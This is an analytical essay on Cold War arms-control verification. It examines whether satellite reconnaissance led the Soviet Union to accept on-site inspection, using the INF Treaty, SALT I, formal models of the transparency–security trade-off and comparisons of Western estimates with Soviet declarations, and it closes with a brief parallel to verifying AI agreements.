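# Did Spy Satellites Make Soviet Military Secrecy Obsolete, and Does the Argument Apply to AI?

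## Soviet secrecy, spy satellites and inspection before 1987

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union treated almost everything about its armed forces as secret. It rejected Western demands for on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors would visit military or industrial sites under agreed rules. In 1986 and 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted inspectors and sometimes offered the Americans more inspection than they were ready for. One explanation is that, because the United States had been flying spy satellites since 1960, Soviet secrecy hid little from Washington by the 1980s and mostly encouraged Western governments to assume the worst. On this account, once Soviet leaders saw this, they had little reason to keep inspectors out.

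Whether that is right depends partly on the purpose of the secrecy, which Soviet officials discussed at length.

### Forty years of refusal

In March 1928, the Soviet government proposed on-site inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating, according to *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history that two Soviet foreign ministry officials wrote for a UN research institute. Most of the Western states rejected the plan. The American secretary of state had already told his delegates that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. Kokeyev and Androsov wrote under Gorbachev and had good reason to present later Soviet refusals of inspection as an error that the new leadership had corrected, but they are fairly candid about the motives for those refusals.

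By 1946 the roles had reversed. The United States had the atomic bomb and proposed international control over nuclear research in the Baruch Plan. Soviet diplomats opposed the plan as an attempt to preserve American superiority, since it would leave existing American bombs intact. They wanted the weapons banned. Kokeyev and Androsov add that Soviet proposals also had to leave the country free to catch up in atomic research if the Americans refused a ban. Inspections of Soviet laboratories in 1947 would have revealed that the country had no bomb and was hurrying to build one.

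The best-known Soviet refusal came in 1955. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955). He offered the plan, soon called Open Skies, as a guard against surprise attack and the start of a fuller inspection system. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, answered two weeks later with rather mild objections. He said that one could hide anything from a camera in countries so large, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other states. By the winter, Soviet officials were calling the plan a menace that would identify targets for the US Air Force (*Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1956).

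This became the official reason, and it was a serious one. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. If American planners also knew exactly where the Soviet weapons were, they could hope for a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A small force depends more on being hard to find than a large one does, so the same photographs would have been worth far more to the Americans than to the Soviets. The exchange was also lopsided because, as the American magazine conceded, anyone could hire a private plane and photograph ninety-nine per cent of the United States.

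Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, had a further reason for the refusal, according to his son Sergei. He feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak its opponent was. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father's partners in Geneva took the refusal to mean that the Soviet Union was concealing something very dangerous. "The Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide," he writes. This is a loyal son's recollection, but it is consistent with the official reason, since photographs would have shown the Americans both where to aim and how few targets there were.

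Western officials could not see the weakness. An American intelligence report of 1946 described any assessment of Soviet military capabilities as "at best an educated guesswork", and *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that the guesses ran high. American agencies came to believe in a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in long-range bombers that did not exist. This was a worst-case estimate, which fills in what is unknown with the most dangerous possibility consistent with the evidence. Such alarm led some senior American officers, including Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, to argue for preventive war. Khrushchev hid his weakness because he feared a first strike, but American ignorance of that weakness was being used to argue for one.

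Eisenhower later complained to Bulganin that the Soviet government had ["steadfastly refused"](Eisenhower) inspection and control.

 

That was not quite fair, because on 10 May 1955, ten weeks before Geneva, Soviet negotiators had offered to let foreign observers watch for the massing of forces from fixed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. Clemens and Griffiths regard the offer as a dramatic movement towards Western positions in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965). In the same proposal, the Soviet government admitted that no inspectorate could be sure of finding hidden nuclear stocks. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," Bulganin said the next day. The Soviet government would accept observers at places agreed in advance, but it resisted any who could choose where to look.

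Khrushchev made the objection in its most general form in September 1959, when he presented a declaration on general and complete disarmament to the UN General Assembly. In it the Soviet Government (1959) objected to control bodies that would gather intelligence on a country's arms while no disarmament was taking place. It also argued that because the same plants can make nuclear material for power stations and for bombs, inspectors looking for diversion would need access to a great many factories, which would amount to a foreign trusteeship over much of the economy. Khrushchev proposed that all states abolish their armed forces within four years and then give inspectors free access, when states would have "nothing to hide from each other". No state disarmed, so the promise of access was never tested.

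### Satellites in place of inspectors

From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet territory without Soviet consent. They flew too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach until a missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the Corona programme flew the first successful American photographic satellite mission. The satellite took photographs on film and returned the film to Earth in a capsule. Gambit satellites followed in 1963 and took closer pictures of fewer places. Hexagon followed in 1971, and its designers meant it to combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's detail. Soviet leaders were poorly placed to object on legal grounds, because Sputnik had passed over the United States without permission in 1957. Muszyński-Sulima argues that this set the precedent for overflight from space.

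By 1968 American analysts were sure enough of their satellite coverage to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They reasoned that Corona satellites would have photographed any new complex. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, such confidence seems to have persuaded American officials that they could check compliance with a treaty from orbit.

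In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. They agreed to verify both by "national technical means", which meant each state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, used without the other side's help. The term was also a euphemism, since neither government discussed its spy satellites in public. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment, and neither had to admit inspectors. During the talks, officers at the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the American satellites, worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites' cameras.

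The Soviet government had thus accepted in a treaty something close to what Khrushchev had refused in 1955, but it kept refusing inspectors for another fourteen years. That delay is hard to explain if satellites were the main reason it eventually accepted inspection. The old objection about targets was much weaker once American satellites were photographing the country, yet Soviet policy on inspection hardly changed. A rare exception was an unratified 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which provided for access to the explosion sites.

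Kokeyev and Androsov identify a different turning point. They argue that caution made sense while the Soviet Union was weaker, but became "an anachronism" once it reached nuclear parity with the United States around 1970. They credit the eventual change to the politicians who came to power after 1985. They describe satellites mainly as a way to check treaties without intruding on a country's military and commercial secrets. Satellites may therefore have prolonged the Soviet refusal to allow inspections, by making arms control possible without inspectors.

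### The reversal

The Soviet position on on-site inspection changed quickly. In January 1984, at the opening of a 35-nation conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dismissed such inspection as an excuse to "peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. On 15 January 1986 the Soviet government published a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons and said it was ready to verify it by on-site inspection as well as national technical means. In August its ambassador in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, accepted inspection of troop movements, limited to one or two visits a year. The agreement the conference adopted in September required each state to accept up to three.

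The INF Treaty followed in December 1987. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range and the United States destroyed 846, and each side admitted the other's inspectors. American negotiators had proposed inspection at "any time and place" in March 1987 and were surprised when the Soviets agreed. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive verification than the United States was prepared to accept. Governments do not usually offer that much when they concede reluctantly, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that Soviet leaders had come to see some benefit in openness.

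### The satellite argument

Stated in full, the satellite argument has three premises.

1. By the mid-1980s satellites and other remote sensors had already revealed most of what Soviet secrecy protected.
2. Secrecy led Western governments to overestimate Soviet forces and to arm against the overestimate.
3. Soviet leaders believed the first two premises and acted on them.

The conclusion is that Soviet leaders admitted inspectors because they had come to see openness as cheap or even advantageous.

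The weak form of the argument holds only that openness would now do the Soviet Union little harm, because inspectors would learn little that the Americans did not already know. This requires the first premise to be true and Soviet leaders to have believed it. It does not explain why they would open up, so it needs a separate motive, such as a wish for treaties that the Americans would not sign without inspection. The strong form holds that openness would benefit the Soviet Union. If secrecy was inflating Western estimates, and Western governments were building weapons to match, then a more open Soviet Union would face fewer weapons. Soviet leaders would therefore have had reason to disclose more than any negotiated agreement required.

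The strong form is also harder to defend because its first two premises are in tension. If satellites had revealed most of what mattered, it is not obvious how Western governments could still have been overestimating Soviet forces by much. Both premises can hold only if the overestimates concerned things that satellite photographs show poorly, such as the quality of a weapon or the plans for using it. In that case, the harmful secrets were ones that satellites had not exposed, and the Soviet Union might have lost a lot by giving them up.

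The strong form of the argument also requires Soviet leaders to have changed their minds about being overestimated. In 1955 Khrushchev thought Western ignorance of his weakness protected him. His successors would have had to come to see that ignorance as harmful, which is easier to imagine of a country with thousands of warheads than of one with very few. The third premise concerns what these leaders believed, and satellites could have made Soviet secrecy worthless without anyone in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, realizing it.

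The question arises again with artificial intelligence, because rival states that agreed to limit its development would each need to check on the other without losing the secrets they most want to keep. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, as they did missile sites, but not the models inside it or the methods that produced them.

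## When a military secret is worth keeping

What a government loses by admitting inspectors depends on what they could learn and how much of it the inspectors' government already knows. The military value of a secret is the harm its owner would suffer if a rival learned it, discounted by the chance that the rival already knows it. Hiding a missile base in a forest has less military value once a satellite has photographed the clearing, even though the base is just as important to its owner.

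The owner has to guess that chance, because governments hide what they know about each other as well as what they have. In June 1964 senior American officials discussed how far intelligence could help verify a freeze on missiles and bombers, and whether this might compromise intelligence sources. They agreed to put the subject in a classified annex for the White House, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*. That annex could have helped a Soviet planner work out which Soviet secrets the Americans already knew.

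### What a secret can hide

A state with a powerful new weapon may keep it secret because a rival who knew about it would find a counter. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its strength for this reason even when doing so leads to war.

Other secrets hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which it thought acceptable only while foreign governments did not know. British ministers worried that if France, a friendly power, found out, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Soviet diplomats had a similar reason for rejecting an American proposal in 1964 to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. They argued that it might disclose the size of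 their stockpile and so endanger their security. The stockpile was much smaller than the American one, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) in a declassified history of its work under President Johnson.

Hiding a weapon's location can protect it from attack even when the rival knows exactly how many weapons there are. Secrecy about quality covers such things as a missile's accuracy or its crew's training. Intentions are harder to observe than any of these. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once other states lifted their sanctions, a plan that no photograph of a factory would have shown.

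Military secrets lose their value at different rates. A country with spy satellites can usually locate a fixed missile site long before it can judge the accuracy of the missile inside, and satellites reveal little about what a general staff plans to do. Whether the Soviet Union had few secrets left by 1985 therefore depends on the kind of secret.

### Transparency against security

Secrets of different kinds are often kept in the same place. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also see other weapons there and learn how best to attack the base, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may therefore weaken the inspected state by exposing its secrets, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. American officials recognized this problem as early as 1951,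 in a CIA estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. It warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets.

Coe and Vaynman built a formal model to find out when the trade-off prevents an agreement. In the model, a state that might arm bargains over a set of disputes with a state that watches it. In each round, the watching state either makes an offer or ends the game with a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. After an offer, the arming state chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to a costly conflict. If the arming state accepts, it decides whether to invest in new arms, at some cost and with a modest chance of success in any one round. If the investment succeeds, both states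 know at once, and the newly armed state can demand better terms. If it fails, the watching state may or may not detect the attempt.

Openness makes arming more likely to be detected. It may also worsen the arming state's prospects in a conflict and improve its rival's, because inspectors learn more than whether the state is arming.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests, and the watching state either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. Both sides know that the arming state is arming, so in this part of the model secrecy only preserves its advantage in case of conflict.

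The two states can avoid these costs by agreeing that one will not arm and that the other will reward it with better terms. Such a deal needs no inspectors if the watching state can detect cheating well enough on its own. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λb − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of investment succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state's satellites and spies detect an investment that fails. S is the surplus the two states create by avoiding an arms race or war, b is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one caught cheating, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a state that cheats would lose it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

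The great powers' naval treaties between the world wars fit this case. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. The treaties limited large warships without providing for inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers.

If satellites and spies are not good enough, the arming state can admit inspectors, which replaces τ with a higher probability of detection. But the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Openness must therefore be high enough to catch cheating and low enough to keep the inspected state safe. If any level of openness meets both conditions, it will support a deal with inspectors. Coe and Vaynman regard the INF Treaty as an example of such a deal.

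No deal is possible if inspectors need more access than a state can safely give. Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is probably the paper's clearest case. To be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and guarding Saddam. But the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that Iraq did not have, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

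The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on what the treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing much of a country's military activity. Bomb-making is small-scale and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them. The gap also depends on the kind of state being inspected. Where newspapers report freely and private firms own the relevant sites, inspectors learn less that their own government did not already know.

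In the model, if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would discover cheating as soon as it began and would be no worse placed to respond than if it had never made the deal. Both states would also save the cost of an arms race. In this model, therefore, the damage that inspectors could do by learning other secrets prevents arms control, and fear of cheating alone would not.

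Satellites can reduce the need for inspectors by detecting cheating themselves. They can also make inspectors less dangerous by already having exposed the other secrets inspectors would come across. The satellite argument depends on the second effect, but Coe and Vaynman's main evidence about satellites concerns the first.

### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a "verified freeze" on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. The proposal failed, but SALT I later limited many of the same forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. In 1964 American officials thought they could not check a freeze without extensive inspections. Soviet negotiators refused inspections, and some Americans also opposed them because they feared inspectors would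 learn about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped them get past Soviet defences. By the time of SALT I, satellites could monitor Soviet missile launchers well enough for the United States to drop its demand for inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, which would put it fifteen years after the freeze proposal. The two governments signed SALT I in 1972, only eight years after the proposal. The mistake does not affect the logic of the comparison, but the correct date leaves less time for the technology to have changed.

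The best evidence for their account is that negotiators changed what they tried to limit. The freeze proposals concerned the missiles themselves, while SALT I limited silos and submarines, because satellites could reliably observe launchers but not missiles. Some American officials had been considering what satellites could verify for years. According to a list of possible agreements published by the U.S. State Department, "our own means of surveillance may be satisfactory" for a reduction in strategic weapons or a ban on deploying missile defences. The list made no such exception for a freeze on production, which happens indoors. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted a two-year halt to building new land-based missile sites, which each side would check by national means. The draft left out missiles at sea, partly because they were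 hard to verify.

The appendix's claim that satellites were the new element is harder to accept, because Corona satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. In 1963 Khrushchev told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that both sides could now photograph each other from orbit. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes American intelligence capabilities for verifying the freeze as already "excellent" in 1964. American officials disagreed about whether to rely on these capabilities, and the agency was more willing to do so than the CIA or the Defense Department.

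That disagreement outlasted the freeze. In March 1967 the United States proposed talks on limits that it would verify itself, although the CIA still had reservations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected to relying on American intelligence alone for anything but fixed weapons on land. In August 1968 senior officials agreed that they could accept verification by American intelligence alone, though they intended to ask for more first. Better photographs must have helped, but American leaders also seem to have become willing to accept doubts that had looked too serious in 1964.

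The balance of forces had changed as well. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved an American lead, which the Soviet Union would not accept, according to the agency's history. Coe and Vaynman mention the Soviet disadvantage only in a footnote. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up, so the comparison cannot show how much satellites contributed to the success of SALT I. Inspection was clearly one of the obstacles in 1964, though. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal.

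The comparison does support a more modest claim, which Egel and Vaynman also make, that satellites made inspectors unnecessary for some agreements. This is a problem for the satellite argument, in which better satellites lead to more inspection. They would do so only if a treaty covered something that satellites could not check, at places whose other secrets satellites had already exposed.

### What openness is worth

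Coe and Vaynman assume that openness never improves the inspected state's position in a conflict. They reason that if a state could reveal a fact and would benefit from doing so, it would have revealed it already, even without a treaty. The second premise of the satellite argument contradicts this because it implies that the Soviet Union was withholding facts it would have benefited from revealing.

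A simple formula allows for both possibilities. Let p be the chance that the rival already knows a fact. Let V be the harm from revealing it, G the gain from correcting the rival's overestimate, and T the gain from a treaty that requires openness. Revealing the fact can do harm or correct an estimate only if the rival did not know it, so V and G both count with probability 1 − p. The state receives T either way. The net gain from openness is then:

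T + (1 − p)(G − V)

In this example, G = 10 and V = 100, so disclosure does far more harm than good. These invented numbers only illustrate how the parts of the formula interact.

| Chance the rival already knows (p) | Net gain with a treaty (T = 20) | Net gain without a treaty (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −52 | −72 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −45 |
| 0.9 | +11 | −9 |

When p is 0.2, the expected loss from disclosure is 0.8 × 90, or 72, far more than the 20 the treaty is worth. When p is 0.9, the expected loss falls to 9, and the state gains 11 overall. Disclosure becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.78. This is the weak form of the satellite argument, in which satellites leave a state with little to lose from openness and the treaty gives it a reason to be open.

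Without the treaty, a state loses by opening up, whatever the value of p. Satellites make the loss smaller, but a state with nothing to gain from a treaty still has no reason to open up.

The strong form of the argument holds only if G is larger than V. If G is 110 and V is still 100, openness benefits the Soviets even without a treaty, but the gain is 8 when p is 0.2 and only 1 when p is 0.9. Better satellites would then have weakened the Soviet motive for admitting inspectors, and the best time to admit them would have been before the first satellite flew.

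A change in V can reverse the sign even when T is zero. If V fell from 100 to 5 as the state's forces grew, while G stayed at 10, openness would be the better choice even with no satellites and no treaty. Kokeyev and Androsov explained that secrecy became an anachronism once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, which amounts to saying that V had fallen.

Leaders act on their own estimates of these quantities, which can be wrong and can change. V may also include political harm at home. Egel and Vaynman note that early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system's authority. A new leader who worried less about that would estimate a smaller V, even if satellite surveillance had not changed.

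### The tension between the first two premises

The first premise requires p in the formula to be high and the second requires it to be low, so they conflict whenever they refer to the same fact. If the rival already knows a fact, disclosing it is safe but cannot correct an overestimate.

Tsarapkin ran into this difficulty in 1964, when he turned down an American proposal for private expert talks on military budgets. He complained both that the Americans were seeking intelligence and that they already knew all they needed to know. If the second complaint was true, the talks would have revealed little, but they would not have reassured anyone either.

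The gains from a treaty are enough to support the weak form of the argument, because they don't depend on inspectors learning anything surprising. But they don't show that openness would have been worthwhile for its own sake.

The strong form can hold if inspecting known things reassures a rival about unknown ones. A rival can know enough to attack a base and still worry about it. An officer choosing targets mainly needs the coordinates, which a satellite can supply. But a defence ministry deciding how many missiles to buy also wants to know whether the buildings contain what they appear to contain, and whether there are more such buildings elsewhere.

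Suppose there is a 0.9 probability, p, that the rival already knows where a base is, and that revealing the location would do harm of 100. A visit then has an expected harm of 10. If the visit also corrects the rival's overestimate of the number of missiles hidden elsewhere, and that correction is worth 30, the state gains 20 even without a treaty. Both premises hold in this example because the rival can know where the base is and still overestimate the number of missiles elsewhere.

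Correcting a rival's overestimate also gives it information. If inspectors convince a rival that there are no hidden missiles, the rival also learns that it has found them all, which is roughly what Khrushchev feared. The calculation needs a second V for that knowledge, and in this example the state gains only if the second V is below 20. That is plausible for a state that could still retaliate after losing every missile on the rival's maps. The strong form therefore depends on finding facts that the Soviet Union could safely reveal and that satellites had missed, leading the West to overestimate Soviet strength.

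## What American satellites could and could not see

President Johnson, as quoted by Muszyński-Sulima, said that satellite photographs alone made the American space programme worth ten times its cost, "because tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". By the 1980s the United States very nearly knew how many Soviet missiles were in silos. It knew much less about missiles in storage, and as late as 1993 the usual estimate of the peak Soviet warhead stockpile was thousands too low. The first premise of the satellite argument, that remote sensors had already revealed most of what Soviet secrecy protected, therefore holds for only some kinds of secret.

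### Cameras and listening posts

Corona's photographs showed objects as big as a building, a submarine or a tank, but usually not their technical details. According to The Space Review, analysts could estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load from Gambit's closer pictures, so they used Corona to find a site and Gambit to measure what was there.

| Satellite | First flown | What it photographed | How the pictures came back |
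|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1960 | Large areas in modest detail | Film capsules, at first after about a day in orbit, then several days of transport and processing |
| Gambit | 1963 | A few chosen targets in fine detail | Film capsules, one per satellite and later two |
| Hexagon | 1971 | Large areas, in detail meant to match Gambit's | Four film capsules, about one a week |
| KH-11 (Kennen) | 1976 | Individual sites, soon enough to follow events | Electronic images, almost at once |

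Harris's *Breakout Part I*, a top-secret draft written for the American arms control agency in about 1976, puts the resolution of the best American satellite photographs at about half a foot, which is fine enough to measure a truck. But the cameras could not see through roofs, and the satellites did not pass over everything often. When the National Reconnaissance Office planned for SALT in 1969, it expected to fly four Hexagon and four Gambit missions a year. In its worst case it would need six of each, partly so that Hexagon could cover built-up areas twice every six months to search for mobile anti-missile launchers. The Soviets could not build a submarine between such visits, but they could move a truck-mounted missile within an hour.

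The United States gathered evidence from radio signals as well as photographs. During test flights, Soviet missiles radioed measurements of their performance to the ground. American stations around the Soviet border recorded these signals, called telemetry, as did ships and aircraft near the end of the flight path. By 1969 the CIA was also developing a satellite, Rhyolite, to collect telemetry from space. Other satellites intercepted radio traffic. A Russian article reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes American satellites designed to monitor Soviet command posts, especially those of the strategic rocket forces.

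### From photographs to counts

A missile silo takes a long time to build and stays where it is, so analysts could count silos by photographing the whole country often enough. Missile submarines come out of a few shipyards, and each class has a fixed number of missile tubes. Heavy bombers are large and need long runways. In late 1987, after a three-year study, the House Intelligence Committee reported "strong confidence" in American monitoring of deployed submarines, bombers and long-range missiles, including missiles on mobile launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had been more guarded when it examined SALT II, warning that American monitoring could not provide absolute certainty and had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons.

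Satellites could photograph Soviet submarines and their missile hatches, but not the warheads under each missile's nose cone. SIPRI (1988), a yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists 64 SS-N-23 missiles on four Delta IV submarines, sixteen on each. The Pentagon had reported ten warheads per missile, or 640 in all. In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to count four per missile, or 256 in all. For the SS-N-20, another submarine missile, the earlier estimate was six to nine warheads and the agreed number was ten. These were counting rules for a future treaty, not the results of an inspection, but SIPRI treated the change to the SS-N-23 as a significant correction.

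Test flights gave analysts some evidence about warheads, though it could be ambiguous. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office tried to define a ban on testing missiles with several warheads. But a satellite dropping film capsules also releases several objects in space. Allen considered the objects' weight, drag and propulsion, and the time and place of their release, and found nothing that would reliably distinguish a warhead test from a capsule drop.

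Accuracy, which largely determines whether a missile can destroy a hardened silo, was even harder to assess. American analysts at first thought the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, all land-based missiles of the 1970s, could do this. They began revising this view in 1985 and concluded that only the SS-18, and perhaps the newer SS-25, could. They had overrated the SS-17 and SS-19 even though American satellites could locate their silos. By SIPRI's count, those two missiles carried 2,716 warheads, about two-fifths of all those on Soviet intercontinental missiles.

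SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could check. Harris thought the habit of setting limits on whatever satellites could check distorted arms control, because something less visible might matter more to the balance of forces.

### The SS-20 before and after the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty is an unusually good test of American estimates, because the Soviet government had to declare its missiles and then destroy them in front of inspectors. The most important missile was the SS-20, which carried three warheads and travelled on a mobile launcher.

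Western governments had been publishing their counts for years. In February 1983 the British minister Lord Belstead told Parliament that 333 SS-20s were operational, up from 300 the previous March, according to Hansard (1983). In October 1985, just after Gorbachev announced that he would dismantle some launchers, the American official Allen Holmes said there was no sign of it. "We still count 441 launchers," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*. The count mattered to the Dutch government, which had said it would accept 48 American cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November.

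The Soviet government declared 405 deployed SS-20s on 405 launchers at 48 bases in the data exchanged under the treaty, which describe the position two years later. SIPRI complains that the Pentagon kept using a count of 441 and refused to acknowledge that 36 launchers had gone. The American count was therefore about 9 per cent too high, a fairly small error for a mobile missile.

The base-by-base figures, which FAS reproduces, suggest why the American estimate was so close. Each SS-20 base had exactly as many fixed garages as launchers, nine at most bases and six at the others, so satellites could have revealed the number of launchers even when some were away in the forest. The missing 36 launchers may have been among another 122 that the Soviet government declared as not deployed. If so, the discrepancy was not an error about how many launchers existed, and Holmes was right that nobody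 had destroyed the missing ones.

A mobile launcher can be reloaded, so the number of missiles mattered as well as the number of launchers. American estimates of the number of missiles were much worse. The Soviet Union declared 245 SS-20s in addition to those deployed, for a total of 650. *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, believed the total was about 1,000. CIA estimates were lower and closer to the Soviet figure. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's most determined opponent, said the agency's data allowed for up to 300 more missiles than the Soviets admitted.

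The figure of 1,000 is approximate, because the agency's estimate was a classified draft that the press reported from unnamed sources. With 441 missiles on launchers, a total of 1,000 would have meant about 560 in storage, more than twice the number declared. Two American agencies with access to much the same photographs disagreed by hundreds about how many missiles were in the warehouses.

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate that the Soviet figures fell broadly within American estimates. He admitted that no inspection system could guarantee that no missiles were hidden, but argued that because the treaty also banned flight tests, Soviet commanders would gradually lose confidence in any they had kept. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official American history, reports that the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20s by May 1991, very close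 to the 650 it had declared. This shows that the declared missiles existed, but it does not rule out a hidden reserve.

The declaration also corrected smaller errors. The Pentagon commonly gave 112 as the number of deployed SS-4s, an older missile, when there were 65. The Soviet Union had been retiring SS-4s for years, so the American count may have been out of date. At Jelgava in Latvia, the Soviet government declared 84 cruise missiles of a type it had tested but not yet deployed.

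### The warhead stockpile

In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, said the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. This was 12,000 more than outsiders generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. If Mikhailov was right, the accepted figure of about 33,000 was more than a quarter too low. He also said Russia had over 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, more than twice the common estimate.

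Warheads are small and are usually kept in bunkers or inside weapons, so outsiders mostly worked from the things that carry them, which are easier to find. SIPRI's tables for 1988 add up to about 11,450 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, a quarter of Mikhailov's figure for the peak. The rest would have been for shorter-range weapons or in reserve. The tables are much less complete on these, with question marks for nuclear demolition charges and no total for artillery shells.

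This is a rougher test than the SS-20, because what was "generally believed" may have been less accurate than an intelligence agency's classified estimate. Mikhailov also had a stake in the matter, since the United States had already agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian uranium and was considering buying more.

| | Western estimate | Soviet or Russian figure | Estimate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed SS-20 launchers | 441 | 405 | 9% too high |
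| All SS-20 missiles | about 1,000 (Defense Intelligence Agency) | 650 | 54% too high |
| Warheads per SS-N-23 | 10 | 4 (agreed counting rule) | 150% too high |
| All Soviet nuclear warheads, 1986 | about 33,000 | 45,000 | 27% too low |

The errors are larger for objects the satellites could not see, but some estimates were too high and others too low. The second premise of the satellite argument requires secrecy to have raised Western estimates, yet secrecy seems to have lowered them for the largest secret in the table.

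### Factories, readiness and plans

The House committee's list of gaps included undeployed missiles, chemical weapons, nuclear testing and conventional forces. Most of these are indoors or underground, or look the same from above whether or not they break a rule. The INF Treaty dealt with one such gap by letting up to thirty American inspectors live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20, and watch its gates around the clock. A satellite could photograph the plant but could not show what was inside a crate leaving it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, illegal under a 1972 treaty, stayed hidden in much the same way.

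Even a clearly visible structure could be hard to interpret. American officials knew that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but its purpose was still in dispute in 1987. Analysts could count parked tanks in satellite images, but could learn little from the count about whether the crews had trained or the engines would start. Intercepted radio traffic was probably a better guide to readiness, as long as the units were using their radios.

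Finding so much may also have made analysts overconfident. Harris quotes Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance expert, who observed that his colleagues had never found anything the Soviets had successfully concealed. This is true by definition, but Katz worried that their many discoveries had made them somewhat smug about what they might have missed.

Plans were the hardest to observe because they had not yet produced anything to photograph. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the 2,200 warheads on American intercontinental missiles and was adding about 500 a year. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections put the Soviet total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. SIPRI's figure for 1988 was 6,846, close to the 7,200 or so that a decade of adding 500 a year would have produced. The satellites were good enough to establish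 the current rate, but the projections were too high because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders meant to speed up. SALT II, which both sides largely observed without ratifying it, also limited what the Soviet Union could build.

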